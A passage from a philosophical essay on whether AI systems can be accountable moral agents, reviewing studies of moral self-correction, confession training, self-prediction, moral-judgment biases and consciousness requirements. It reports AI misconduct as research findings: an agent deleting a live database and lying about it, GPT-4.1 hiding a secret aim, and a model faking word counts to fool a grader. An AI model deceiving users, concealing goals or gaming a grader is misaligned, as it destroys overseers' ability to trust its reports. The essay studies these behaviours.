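Later research has questioned how deep the ability goes. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models are neither morally sensitive nor good at using outside feedback. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can tell when their output is immoral but struggle to identify what made it so, and that they rely on shortcuts in wording when they correct it. Training a model to get better at both diagnosis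 and correction was also hard. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) accepts that unaided correction improves the output, but cites evidence that it does little to change the immorality detectable in the model's internal states.

If these results are right, the models were conforming to the standard without accepting it, much like a man who has learned which jokes get him into trouble but still finds them funny. Fleig-Goldstein's doubts about reading internal states apply here too, so the evidence from wording and behaviour deserves more weight.

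### Admitting misconduct

A model may know that it did something wrong and deny it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, mention a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database and then lied about it to the user. They tested whether training could make a model more honest about such behaviour. In each of four tasks, they gave GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a secret aim, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost far more. They told the model to keep the aim confidential, then asked whether it had one.

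Without extra training, the model never admitted its hidden aim. Li and colleagues then trained it on 770 short exchanges about school subjects, in which it answered a question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been correct. After this training, it scored 0.98 on admitting hidden aims, where 1 means that it admitted every hidden aim and never confessed to one it did not have. None of the training examples involved hidden aims, so the model seems to have learned a fairly general habit of answering honestly about itself.

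This comes close to acknowledging an act as one's own, but the model reported what its instructions had told it to do, whether or not it had succeeded, so it was admitting to an aim more than to an act. It also kept pursuing its hidden aims about as successfully as before. If a person admitted whenever a client asked that he was padding the bill, but kept padding it, we would doubt that he accepted the standard he admitted to breaking.

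OpenAI has trained models with separate rewards for completing a task and for reporting honestly on the result. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes models that first complete a task and then write a "confession", which states what the answer should have achieved and whether it did. The training rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps the reward it got by cheating.

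They expect this to work because admitting to a trick is easier than doing the task properly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the program that grades it. Cheating will earn it more reward on average. If it then lies in its confession, it may again have a 50% chance of fooling the grader. But if it points out exactly how it cheated, the grader can easily check this, so the chance of reward is probably higher than 50%.

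In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with set numbers of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence that did not have 12 words. As training continued, the grader became worse at catching such failures, while the model's confessions became more accurate, reaching nearly 100%. The models' false confessions came more often from confusion than from deliberate misconduct, presumably because a model can't report a failure it hasn't detected.

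These experiments test whether a model can recognise and report that it broke a standard. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that confessions report misconduct but don't prevent it. A confession that carries no penalty is also weak evidence that the model accepts the standard. An employee who could report her own theft and keep the money would have no reason to hide it, even if she saw nothing wrong with stealing.

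Another approach makes it unclear who is confessing. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an honest "persona" that exists only in a small set of additional weights. These are switched off while the model does its main work, so training the persona cannot change how the model behaves. The persona is like an auditor who can read all of a company's files but takes no part in its decisions. Her report may be completely accurate, but if she writes "I did this", she is describing someone else's action. One could reply that the persona and the main model share most of their weights and belong to one deployed system, as a person's conscience belongs to her. This reply is more convincing if the persona's reports can affect what the system does next.

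### Knowing what one would do again

A person usually needs some idea of what she is prone to do before she can change her conduct. Someone who knows that she gives in to pushy customers can decide on her lowest price before they arrive. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether language models have this self-knowledge, using nine evaluations of faults such as lying under pressure and breaking company policy on 12 versions of models from six developers. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave in when a user disputed its correct answers in various school and university subjects. They then asked the model to predict its own rates.

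The predictions were almost useless, with an average correlation of 0.04 between what models predicted and what they did, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject. Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar asked the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", the answers matched the model's own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched it slightly better, at 0.35. The predictions seem to reflect how AI systems tend to behave, but little of how each model differs from the rest.

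Models did answer differently about themselves in one respect, predicting rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The three most advanced models were no better at identifying their own tendencies. Training a model on records of its behaviour helped it predict that behaviour but also changed how it behaved, so its predictions partly described its behaviour before the training.

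These models were predicting what they would do, so the result doesn't contradict the evidence that models can learn to admit what they have just done. But even when a model reports on its past behaviour, its training affects how reliable the report is. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow set of bad examples. Whether their descriptions of themselves matched their behaviour depended on the subject of those examples.

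A system can also improve without knowing itself well. If an automated ambulance dispatcher writes "never send the last ambulance to a minor injury on an icy night" in its notes and reads them before every shift, it doesn't need to predict how it would behave without them.

### Whether remorse must be felt

Remorse has parts that one can describe without mentioning feeling, although many people would say that it is a feeling and that an apology means little without it. A surgeon who feels remorse about leaving a swab in a patient keeps thinking about what she did and what the patient went through. She judges that it was wrong and that she did it. She wants to put it right, even if doing so harms her own interests, and she becomes more careful. Each part concerns attention, judgment, motivation or conduct, so a system without consciousness might have it.

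An apology can involve a loss without involving pain. An automated dispatcher that has made a mistake might volunteer evidence that leads the city to hand half its district to another system, even though it would otherwise have tried to keep those calls. This is a reply to the objection that remorse has to hurt. The objection has some force when the dispatcher loses nothing by apologising, because the affected family may then feel that they have received a form letter. But suffering does not establish remorse either, since an offender may be miserable only because he has been caught.

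Many owners think their dog looks guilty after stealing food. Fleig-Goldstein cites experiments in which dogs gave this look when they expected a scolding, even if they had done nothing wrong. The dog may well feel anxious, but anxiety unconnected to having done wrong is not remorse.

It is harder to say whether remorse can exist with no feeling at all. If the surgeon were in shock and felt nothing for weeks, but still told the patient the truth, paid for the second operation, and changed how her team counts swabs, it would be unfair to call her remorseless. But she has felt remorse before and could feel it again, so her case shows only that a person can act from remorse without feeling it at the time. Someone who thinks the word "remorse" requires a capacity for feeling can say that the dispatcher would have something else that serves the same function.

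Whether a system feels remorse may not matter much for accountability. We hold remorseless murderers accountable, so actual remorse can't be a condition of being accountable. If a capacity for remorse is necessary, it is probably because an accountable agent must be able to grasp that it wronged someone and respond to that. The functional parts of remorse are enough for this, unless grasping the wrong itself requires feeling.

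Current language models often lack the functional parts of remorse. Fleig-Goldstein notes that after ruining a user's work, a model may answer the user's complaint with "That's an excellent observation". Developers could easily train it to apologise constantly, but an agent with remorse has to recognise when it has something to apologise for, which requires telling a mistake that harmed somebody from an ordinary change of mind in a discussion.

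### Agents that cannot or will not admit a mistake

If we remove only the dispatcher's ability to recognise errors, it no longer seems accountable. This may be because it uses the same ability before and after acting. If it could never recognise that a past decision had broken a standard, it could hardly have recognised that a planned decision would break one, which would leave it in much the same position as the bear.

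Suppose the dispatcher can judge its plans but cannot review them once the ambulance has left. It would still be accountable for sending the ambulance to the ankle injury. A drunk driver who dies in the crash he causes is to blame, even though he can never admit his mistake, repair the harm or do better. So an agent needs to be able to recognise that an action breaks a standard, but it can be accountable for an action it can never correct.

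Refusing to admit a mistake does not excuse it. A surgeon who knows that she left a swab inside a patient and blames the nurse is more blameworthy than one who admits it. A surgeon who sincerely believes that she never makes mistakes is harder to judge. We could check whether she would recognise the same mistake in a colleague. If she would, she resembles a careless nurse, because she has the ability to notice the mistake but fails to apply it to herself.

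Tsui's experiment compares how language models handle the same mistake in a user's message and in their own answer. A model that corrects the mistake only in the user's message can't be excused on the grounds that it was unable to recognise it. It might still be excused if it couldn't have stopped to check its answer by itself. A surgeon can decide to double-check her work, but it is unclear whether a model can do the same if it recovers only when somebody else adds "Wait".

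Fleig-Goldstein sorts failures by what causes them, and mainly by whether the agent could reasonably have improved. A driver who misses a speed sign because another car is overtaking dangerously has an excuse. One who misses it because he is upset about work deserves a ticket but can keep his licence. One who is repeatedly caught driving drunk should lose it, because he has shown he is not a competent driver. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that no agent is both competent and beyond reform. Someone who never improves, however often others point out the fault, lacks the capacity and is not blameworthy, although we may still have to restrain him.

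This makes it too easy to escape blame. A landlord who has ignored every complaint for thirty years would be less blameworthy than one who sometimes listened. Failing to improve is evidence that someone can't improve, but he may also not want to. One way to find out is to change what he stands to lose. If the landlord fixes the heating within a day whenever an inspector is due, he was able to all along. An inquiry could run the same test on a dispatcher that denies every mistake, by checking whether it stops making them when they start to lower its score.

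## Recognising and understanding moral reasons

A hypothetical program trades shares for an investment fund. It decides what to buy and sell, places the orders, records its trades, forecasts prices, and changes its methods when they lose money. One day it predicts that if it suddenly sells its shares in a small company, other investors will panic, the company will lay off 400 people, and the program can buy the shares back at half the price. It sells, and the layoffs matter to its calculation only because they push the price down further.

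The program can decide, act, remember, foresee and correct its errors, but blaming it would make no more sense than blaming the chess program for capturing the knight, because it has no notion of wronging anybody. The same is true of some animals and very young children. A jay can remember where another jay hid its food, wait until the owner has flown off, and take it. A two-year-old can take another child's biscuit in much the same way.

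A system might lack moral concepts, the ability to respond to moral reasons, or an understanding of why those reasons matter. Semler treats all three as necessary for moral agency.

### Moral concepts

Having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it accurately and appropriately. Semler suggests it may also require systematic use. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. If the dispatcher labels lying to a patient "wrong" and delaying an ambulance "costly", but can't make sense of the suggestion that delaying an ambulance might be wrong, it has attached a label to certain phrases without having the concept of wrongness.

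The system must also distinguish wrongness from rule-breaking. Psychologists test this in children by asking whether something would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Young children tend to say that hitting would still be wrong but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine. The dispatcher might have one rule about logging calls in capital letters and another about putting the sickest people first. If it thought that both would be equally acceptable to ignore once the rules were abolished, it would understand rules but not wrongness.

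A moral agent doesn't need a correct moral theory, or a complete grasp of any concept. (Whether it must have felt pain to have the concept of pain is a question for the next section.)

### Responding to moral reasons

A system could have moral concepts and never use them when deciding what to do. Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities:

- **Noticing what matters.** The dispatcher picks out the danger to a likely cardiac patient from everything else it knows about the night.
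- **Treating it as a reason.** The dispatcher counts that danger against sending the last ambulance away.
- **Changing course accordingly.** The dispatcher decides differently when the reasons are different, for instance when the first caller is bleeding heavily.

A person can have one of these capacities without the other. In one of Semler's examples, Aleks can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He might see that the injury is morally significant without counting it against the short route. Another man might know that causing pain is a reason against an action but be so bad at reading faces that he often fails to notice he is causing it. Aleks seems callous, but the other man may have an excuse.

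John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), use "receptivity" for recognising reasons and "reactivity" for acting on them. They apply both tests to the process that actually produced the action, and they require much more receptivity than reactivity. A responsible agent must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and some of these must be moral reasons. But it only has to act differently in at least one possible situation where it has sufficient reason to do so. They require so little reactivity because weak-willed people often see what they ought to do and don't do it, and we still blame them.

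Suppose one version of the dispatcher judges that it should hold the ambulance back whenever the chance of a cardiac call is above 20%, but does so only at 90%. This version is weak-willed but passes both tests. Another version holds the ambulance back at 30% and at 90%, but sees no reason to at 60%. It does the right thing more often than the first, but it fails because the reasons it recognises form no understandable pattern.

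Fischer and Ravizza defend the low bar by claiming that an agent that can act on one reason can act on any. Alfred Mele objects with the case of a man so afraid of going outdoors that he won't go next door for his daughter's wedding, though he would run out if his house were on fire. It doesn't follow that he could have gone to the wedding. Similarly, a dispatcher that recognised the danger to patients but would hold an ambulance back for no reason except to save fuel would pass the test as they state it. It seems better to require that an agent be able to act on moral reasons in particular, though this raises a problem about psychopaths.

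### Hills's six abilities

A system could respond to moral reasons by looking up their weights in a rulebook, without understanding why they have those weights. The philosopher Alison Hills, whom Semler quotes, describes understanding why a claim is true as a set of six abilities. Let *p* be the claim that it was wrong to send the last ambulance to a caller with a sprained ankle, and let *q* be the reason it was wrong, namely that someone else was likely to need the ambulance to survive, while the caller could safely wait.

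Some of the abilities concern a similar case. Let *p′* be the claim that it was wrong to give a hospital's last intensive-care bed to a patient who only needed overnight monitoring, and let *q′* be the reason it was wrong.

| Ability | What the dispatcher would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Listen to a paramedic's explanation and see that it would not apply if the caller had been bleeding to death |
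| Explain why *p* in its own words | Tell the family why the decision was wrong without repeating the paramedic's phrases |
| Conclude *p* from *q* | Work out from the facts about the two patients that sending the ambulance would be wrong |
| Conclude *p′* from *q′* | Work out from the facts about the hospital that giving away the bed would be wrong |
| Given *p*, supply *q* | Hear only that the decision was wrong, and identify the likely cardiac call as the reason |
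| Given *p′*, supply *q′* | Hear only that giving away the bed was wrong, and work out why |

A dispatcher with the single rule "never send the last ambulance to a minor injury" could conclude that the ankle decision was wrong, but the rule would not help it judge the decision about the bed. It would also refuse the last ambulance to someone who had sprained an ankle on a mountain in a snowstorm and would freeze before morning.

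Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor think a moral agent must understand the "fabric of moral life" in a rich and embodied way. Semler replies that most humans lack this understanding, since even moral philosophers struggle to make their views coherent.

Paulina Sliwa thinks Hills asks for too much in another way, because someone can understand that an action is wrong without being able to explain it. A man who makes a joke at a funeral may know at once that it was cruel but be unable to say why, and he is still to blame for it. Accountability therefore probably does not require the ability to explain. There is a stronger case for requiring the ability to reach roughly the right conclusion in a new case, since an agent without it could not know that it was about to do wrong unless somebody had already told it.

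Gudmunsen argues that an artificial system could in principle respond to moral reasons, but that many such systems would not be responsible because they rely on moral deference, which means taking their moral verdicts from others. If the dispatcher sent every hard case to an ethics committee and obeyed the answer, the committee would be doing the moral thinking. A nurse who follows other people's protocols is still accountable, because she could usually work out for herself why leaving a patient unattended is wrong. Deference therefore matters to accountability mainly when a system can do nothing else.

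### Psychopathy and autism

Psychopathy and autism are the usual test cases for whether moral agency requires empathy. Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that it does not, because autistic people lack empathy but still deliberate about what is right and make moral judgments.

Elisa Aaltola (2014) thinks "empathy" covers two different abilities. Cognitive empathy is the ability to represent what somebody else thinks or feels, and affective empathy is the ability to share the feeling. According to the research that Semler cites, autistic people tend to have high affective and low cognitive empathy, while psychopaths have the reverse. Aaltola concludes that moral agency requires affective empathy. If she is right, Kennett's example shows only that it doesn't require much cognitive empathy. (These are generalisations about groups, and individuals vary a great deal.)

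Aaltola's argument assumes that psychopaths are not moral agents and that their low affective empathy is the reason. Semler questions both assumptions. Psychopaths may understand moral concepts but choose to ignore them or lack the motivation to follow them, in which case they are still moral agents, but bad ones. The evidence about their grasp of moral concepts is mixed. In 1995 James Blair reported that psychopaths in secure hospitals failed to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. But in 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues found that prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they could tell the two apart.

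If psychopaths are not moral agents, the reason could be something other than their lack of empathy. They have many problems with rational self-governance, such as difficulty controlling their behaviour, and these might make them less responsive to reasons in general. Because psychopathy affects several capacities at once, it is a poor test of whether moral agency requires empathy.

We can also describe what a psychopath might lack without mentioning feeling. Suppose a swindler sees exactly how lonely a widow is and uses this to decide what to say to her. He has noticed something morally important, and it affects what he does, but he treats it as information about how to get her money, not as a reason to leave her alone. The trading program uses the layoffs in the same way.

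Most of us would blame the swindler more if he could see that his victim's loneliness is a reason to leave her alone and simply didn't care. He is also blameworthy under Fischer and Ravizza's account, provided that he would sometimes act on a sufficient reason, such as a police officer at the door. The stricter requirement that Mele's example suggests would excuse him if no moral reason could ever move him. This result is uncomfortable, and it gives people who find it unacceptable some reason to keep the weaker requirement.

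An artificial dispatcher without affective empathy might still represent a patient's fear accurately and count it as a reason to hurry, so it would not necessarily resemble a psychopath. Semler thinks this ability would be enough for moral agency, but admits that no existing agent has cognitive empathy without any affective empathy, so there is no direct evidence.

### Whether language models notice what matters

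Most tests of moral judgment tell the subject which facts to consider. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify the relevant facts themselves. Six models and some members of the public read 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why each one mattered, reached a conclusion, and said what else they would want to know. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of the five tasks, and four models did better at identifying the relevant features.

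Published scenarios leave out most irrelevant details, so their writers have already picked out much of what matters. The models may also have seen these scenarios in training. Kilov and colleagues therefore wrote 12 new ones that avoided morally loaded words and mixed important facts with unimportant ones. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at identifying the relevant features, and the other three did about as well as the public. All six were still about as good as the public at giving reasons and reaching conclusions.

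The differences were modest. At identifying features in the published scenarios, GPT-4o's answer had a 58% chance of being preferred to the public's. In the new scenarios, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had a 41% chance. These percentages come from the models' scores in the analysis, 0.33 and −0.35, using the formula 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−score)). The researchers had picked the best public answer to each scenario, so the models were compared with better answers than an ordinary person would give. Professional philosophers did no better than the public, which might mean that they have no special skill at this or that the people judging the answers couldn't recognise it.

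These models are now old, and some of the newer agents that Zhou and colleagues tested rarely did harm. Other agents wrote down a danger and went ahead anyway, so recognising a moral reason did not guarantee acting on it.

### Whether moral judgments stay the same when the reasons do

An agent that responds to moral reasons should change its verdict when the reasons change, but not when only the wording changes. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, set a moral rule against the greater good. The other nine involved a choice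 between personal interests and the group's.

In the 13 moral dilemmas, the models had a stronger "omission bias" than the humans, meaning they usually preferred doing nothing. In questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

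Further studies with 474 and 491 people found that most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. 404 Media reports that, on everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts, the gap between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points in humans and 9.8 to 33.7 in the models. A dispatcher with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to send the ambulance and when asked whether to hold it back. A version of Llama without chatbot training had neither bias, so Cheung and colleagues think that training models to be good chatbots probably caused both biases.

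Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested omission bias with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, you say whether you would have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and you say whether you would stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second.

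Eight mostly small or older models gave this pair of answers in between 6% and 55% of scenarios. Larger models did so less often, with a rate of 49% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The average rate was about 30%, compared with 17% in a random selection of scenarios, because the researchers had chosen scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories disagreed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias, but it recommended acting in both versions 23% of the time, which is just as inconsistent about what should happen to the deer.

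Answering "no" twice isn't always a mistake. Many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and they could refuse both to order the deer's death and to interfere with a friend. A bias towards the word "no" is harder to defend, because nobody thinks the word itself matters morally.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, examined bias in answers to yes-or-no questions, using 20 dilemmas, ten recent models and 1.35 million trials. A model might favour "yes" because of the verdict it expresses, the word itself, or its position, which is often first. The biggest overall bias, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, was −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from the order of the options. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning appeared almost unbiased at −0.08, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards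 approving verdicts, whatever word or letter expressed them.

The models were much steadier when they rated how acceptable each option was. Rewording the question typically moved their position by about 0.14 on the same scale. When they wrote their decision in free text, it mostly agreed with their ratings. Many of the inconsistencies in earlier studies may therefore come from the way models answer forced questions, and their underlying judgment may still be sound. But if the dispatcher releases ambulances by answering "yes" or "no", a bias in its answers can still kill someone.

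*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdict. This makes studies that use only one wording hard to interpret. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* used one wording to ask two models, a thousand times each, whether to divert a trolley to save more lives. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini, a reasoning model, 99.2%. Repeating the same wording can't show how much of this difference reflects the models' moral views.

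Changing who tells the story affects models' moral verdicts more than small changes of wording do. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments from four models. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of verdicts, hardly more than the share that changed when the models answered the same question again. Telling the same story from another point of view reversed 24.3%. A change of narrator leaves the facts of the conflict unchanged, so it shouldn't matter this often, although it can sometimes be informative because people describe their own behaviour favourably.

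*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training can make a model's verdicts more consistent without making them more independent of who tells the story. After training, reversing the order of the options changed the model's verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But when each side of the same conflict told the story, the model still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases, compared with 45.3% before. A dispatcher with this fault would give extra weight to whichever patient was on the line.

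A model can be consistent without being right, since one that always recommended doing nothing would never contradict itself. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that when only the framing of the prompt changed, models contradicted their own moral reasoning in from almost none to 78% of cases. But *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) found that making models stick to one moral framework reduced their accuracy by 7 percentage points. Weighing several kinds of reason may produce better judgments even though it makes them less uniform.

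### What a good moral explanation is evidence of

If a human dispatcher passed all six of Hills's tests, we would have little doubt that she understood why the ambulance decision was wrong. A language model can pass them after training on thousands of similar explanations, so its passing is weaker evidence of understanding. To test this further, we have to use cases unlike any in its training and check whether the reasons it gives fit its choices.

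In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave six classic dilemmas to 13 models and sorted more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which range from avoiding punishment to appealing to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of answers from human adults, and the models reasoned at nearly the same stage whatever the dilemma. Kasat and colleagues suggest that the models have learned to sound morally mature without the development that maturity normally requires, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

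This isn't strong evidence against moral understanding. A machine might acquire it without growing up the way a child does, and if a person appealed to human rights in all six dilemmas, that wouldn't show that she didn't understand them.

Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, also gave high-stage justifications for choices that the researchers classed as lower-stage. This does not necessarily show a mismatch between the models' reasons and choices, because Kohlberg's stages describe a person's reasons, and people at the same stage can make opposite choices. A clearer and more worrying mismatch would be a model saying that a patient's life outweighed everything else and then choosing the option that saved money.

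Two dispatchers could answer every question identically but act for different reasons. One might hold ambulances back because a patient might otherwise die, and the other because it predicts that its trainers will approve. Kasat and colleagues accept that behavioural tests alone cannot settle whether a model genuinely reasons morally, and Keshet denies that reasons guide language models' outputs at all.

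More questions of the same kind won't distinguish the two dispatchers. The inquiry could instead test what each one does when saving the patient would displease the trainers. It could also alter a dispatcher's internal representation of the danger and check whether its decision changes, as Esakkiraja and colleagues did with decisions about tools. If only the expected approval affected the decision, the danger to the patient was not the dispatcher's reason for helping.

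That dispatcher might still be accountable. An employee who treats customers well only when her manager is watching is to blame if she cheats them when he leaves, because she can see why cheating them is wrong. The dispatcher would be in the same position if it could recognise the patient's danger as a reason in its own right but had let its trainers' approval outweigh that reason. If it could recognise the danger only as something its trainers cared about, it would be much more like the trading program.

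## Arguments that a moral agent must be conscious

Suppose the dispatcher has every capacity discussed so far but is not conscious. It weighs reasons, foresees deaths, notices when it has broken a rule, and holds ambulances back because a patient might otherwise die. Some philosophers would say this is impossible because at least one of those capacities requires consciousness. Others would say a system could have them all and still lack something that blame requires.

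### Free choice, pride and shame

Himma argues in both ways:

1. A moral agent is something that is accountable for its behaviour.
2. Accountability requires the capacity to choose one's acts freely and the capacity to know right from wrong.
3. Both capacities presuppose consciousness.
4. Praise and censure are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states such as pride and shame.
5. Therefore, only a conscious being can be a moral agent.

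Consciousness isn't enough on this view. Himma points out that dogs perform acts, but that only people can deliberate on reasons.

Himma's example of someone not choosing freely is a man affected by a rage-inducing drug. The man is conscious throughout, so his case doesn't tell us whether a free agent has to be conscious. Himma's claim about deliberation is more relevant. When people deliberate, they usually experience something, such as hesitation or the attraction of one option. But a woman with two job offers may go to bed undecided and wake up knowing which she will take. Some of the weighing apparently happened without her experiencing it.

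Himma could correctly reply that the woman thought about the job offers consciously before she fell asleep, so her case has the same limit as that of the driver who brakes without noticing. But the salaries and commuting times had to be available to her reasoning, which is access consciousness, and once they were, it is hard to say what felt experience needed to add.

Knowing right from wrong also seems possible without any particular experience, since people still know it while thinking about something else. The arguments below address the harder question of whether a being that had never felt anything could acquire this knowledge.

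The premise about praise and censure runs together two ways in which they could be irrational. They might be pointless, or the agent might not deserve them. Semler accepts that if we praise someone to make her happy, it is a mistake to praise something that can't be happy, but holds that a non-conscious agent could still be praiseworthy. A soldier who dies saving a comrade will never feel proud of it, yet he deserves the praise. Since he could have felt pride while he was alive, Himma can accept this example. But Himma's support for the premise is mainly that it "seems irrational" to censure something that isn't conscious, and this is exactly what Semler denies. (Whether it makes sense to punish something that can't suffer is a question for the next section.)

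### Véliz's moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) sets a narrower requirement. She thinks a moral agent must be sentient, by which she means able to feel pleasure and pain. A being that could see colours but could not feel pleasure or pain would not qualify.

She imagines "moral zombies", which behave exactly as human moral agents do. They give to charity, insult people and betray their friends, but they never rejoice at saving a life or feel guilty for taking one. Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such creatures. She denies that we can conceive of them as moral agents, and she thinks that algorithms resemble them, at least in the decisions that algorithms have taken over from people. Her argument goes roughly like this:

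1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. To do so, it must understand what it is to harm or benefit someone, and this understanding must be able to move it.
3. Only a being that has felt pain and pleasure can have this understanding.
4. Only a being that has feelings can be moved by it.
5. Algorithms feel nothing.
6. Therefore, algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz admits that she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but adds that she can't prove it of rocks either. We have stipulated that the dispatcher feels nothing. Semler agrees that moral agents need to understand moral reasons and act on them, so the dispute is about whether understanding and motivation require feeling.

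Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that the zombie has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, if a robot offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping, she thinks the person's aching arms only trigger an instruction and are not a reason for the robot.

### Understanding pain without having felt it

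Semler replies that there are two concepts of pain. The first-personal concept includes what pain feels like. We use the third-personal concept when somebody else is in pain, for example when we see a colleague burn his hand and tell him to put it under the tap. An agent with only the third-personal concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. Semler thinks this is enough for an agent to know its obligations and how to meet them.

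The dispatcher might have to compare one caller's sprained ankle with another caller's kidney stone. It needs to know how bad each pain is, and it can learn this from what people say about the pain and what they would give up to avoid it. It is hard to think of a decision it would get wrong only because it didn't know what a kidney stone feels like. Semler quotes a similar point by Lidal Dror, who writes about whether people can understand forms of oppression they haven't suffered. Dror thinks what matters is "that (and perhaps how much) someone was hurt".

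Véliz thinks an agent needs only some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, from which it can work out the kinds it has not felt. For example, someone who has never given birth can empathise with a woman in labour.

Semler doubts that we understand others' suffering by extending our own experience, and offers three counterexamples. Mel has been sad but never depressed. If she told a depressed friend that she understood depression because she had been sad, the friend could fairly object. People who have never been refugees can see that being one matters morally. Many of us also think it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

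These examples show that the experiences needn't match. But everyone in them has felt something bad, as Semler acknowledges, and Mel's sadness may be part of why she can see that depression is bad at all. People born unable to feel physical pain come a little closer to what Semler needs, since they can surely understand that it is wrong to break someone's arm. But they have presumably felt fear and grief, so Véliz could say they have the minimal experience she requires.

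Semler therefore asks Véliz's side to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough to understand that causing it is wrong, and why some acquaintance with pain would help anybody understand morality more broadly.

It is especially hard to explain how experiencing pain would help someone understand morality more broadly. For example, a man who secretly reads his flatmate's diary wrongs her even if she never finds out and so never suffers. Remembering what a burn feels like won't help him understand why this is wrong. Véliz could say that if nothing had ever mattered to him, he couldn't grasp that her privacy matters to her. That is plausible, but it changes the role of experience from providing knowledge about pain to providing the ability to care about anything.

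### Whether caring requires feeling

Véliz thinks a moral agent must be conscious because it must be able to feel. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anybody to act and that we also need passions. She describes feelings as an "internal moral lab". When we consider doing something that would injure another person, we remember pain and flinch, and this holds us back. She argues that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that an algorithm could at most have a list of "values" with a numerical weight for each.

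Hume claimed that action requires desire as well as belief. Semler points out that a popular modern version of Hume's view defines desire by its role of combining with beliefs to produce action. For example, Thea wants a marker so that she can write on the whiteboard, and there needn't be anything it is like for her to want it. One might object that Thea wants the marker only as a means, and that if we keep asking why, we will reach something she has feelings about. Semler replies that the next step is a desire to share her knowledge, an abstract goal with no particular feeling attached. Even if Thea later feels fulfilled, she doesn't feel that way while looking for the marker.

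This shows that a desire can operate without a feeling at the time, but not that a being with no feelings at all would have desires. Perhaps Thea has abstract goals only because she can find things satisfying.

Semler also argues that the claim that moral motivation requires feeling conflicts with most philosophers' rejection of psychological egoism, one version of which holds that people do everything for their own pleasure. But Véliz is not committed to egoism. She needs feeling to be the cause of moral action, and can agree that the aim is usually somebody else's good. If a woman doesn't hurt a child because she flinches at the thought, a feeling moves her, but it doesn't follow that her aim is to stop flinching.

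The evidence about humans is mixed. The behaviour of the patients with hippocampal damage suggests that moral motivation doesn't depend on imagining outcomes in the detail Véliz describes. But their strong emotional arousal suggests that feeling supplied much of their motivation. Semler accepts that human morality may depend on emotion, and that an agent without emotion would need another source of motivation.

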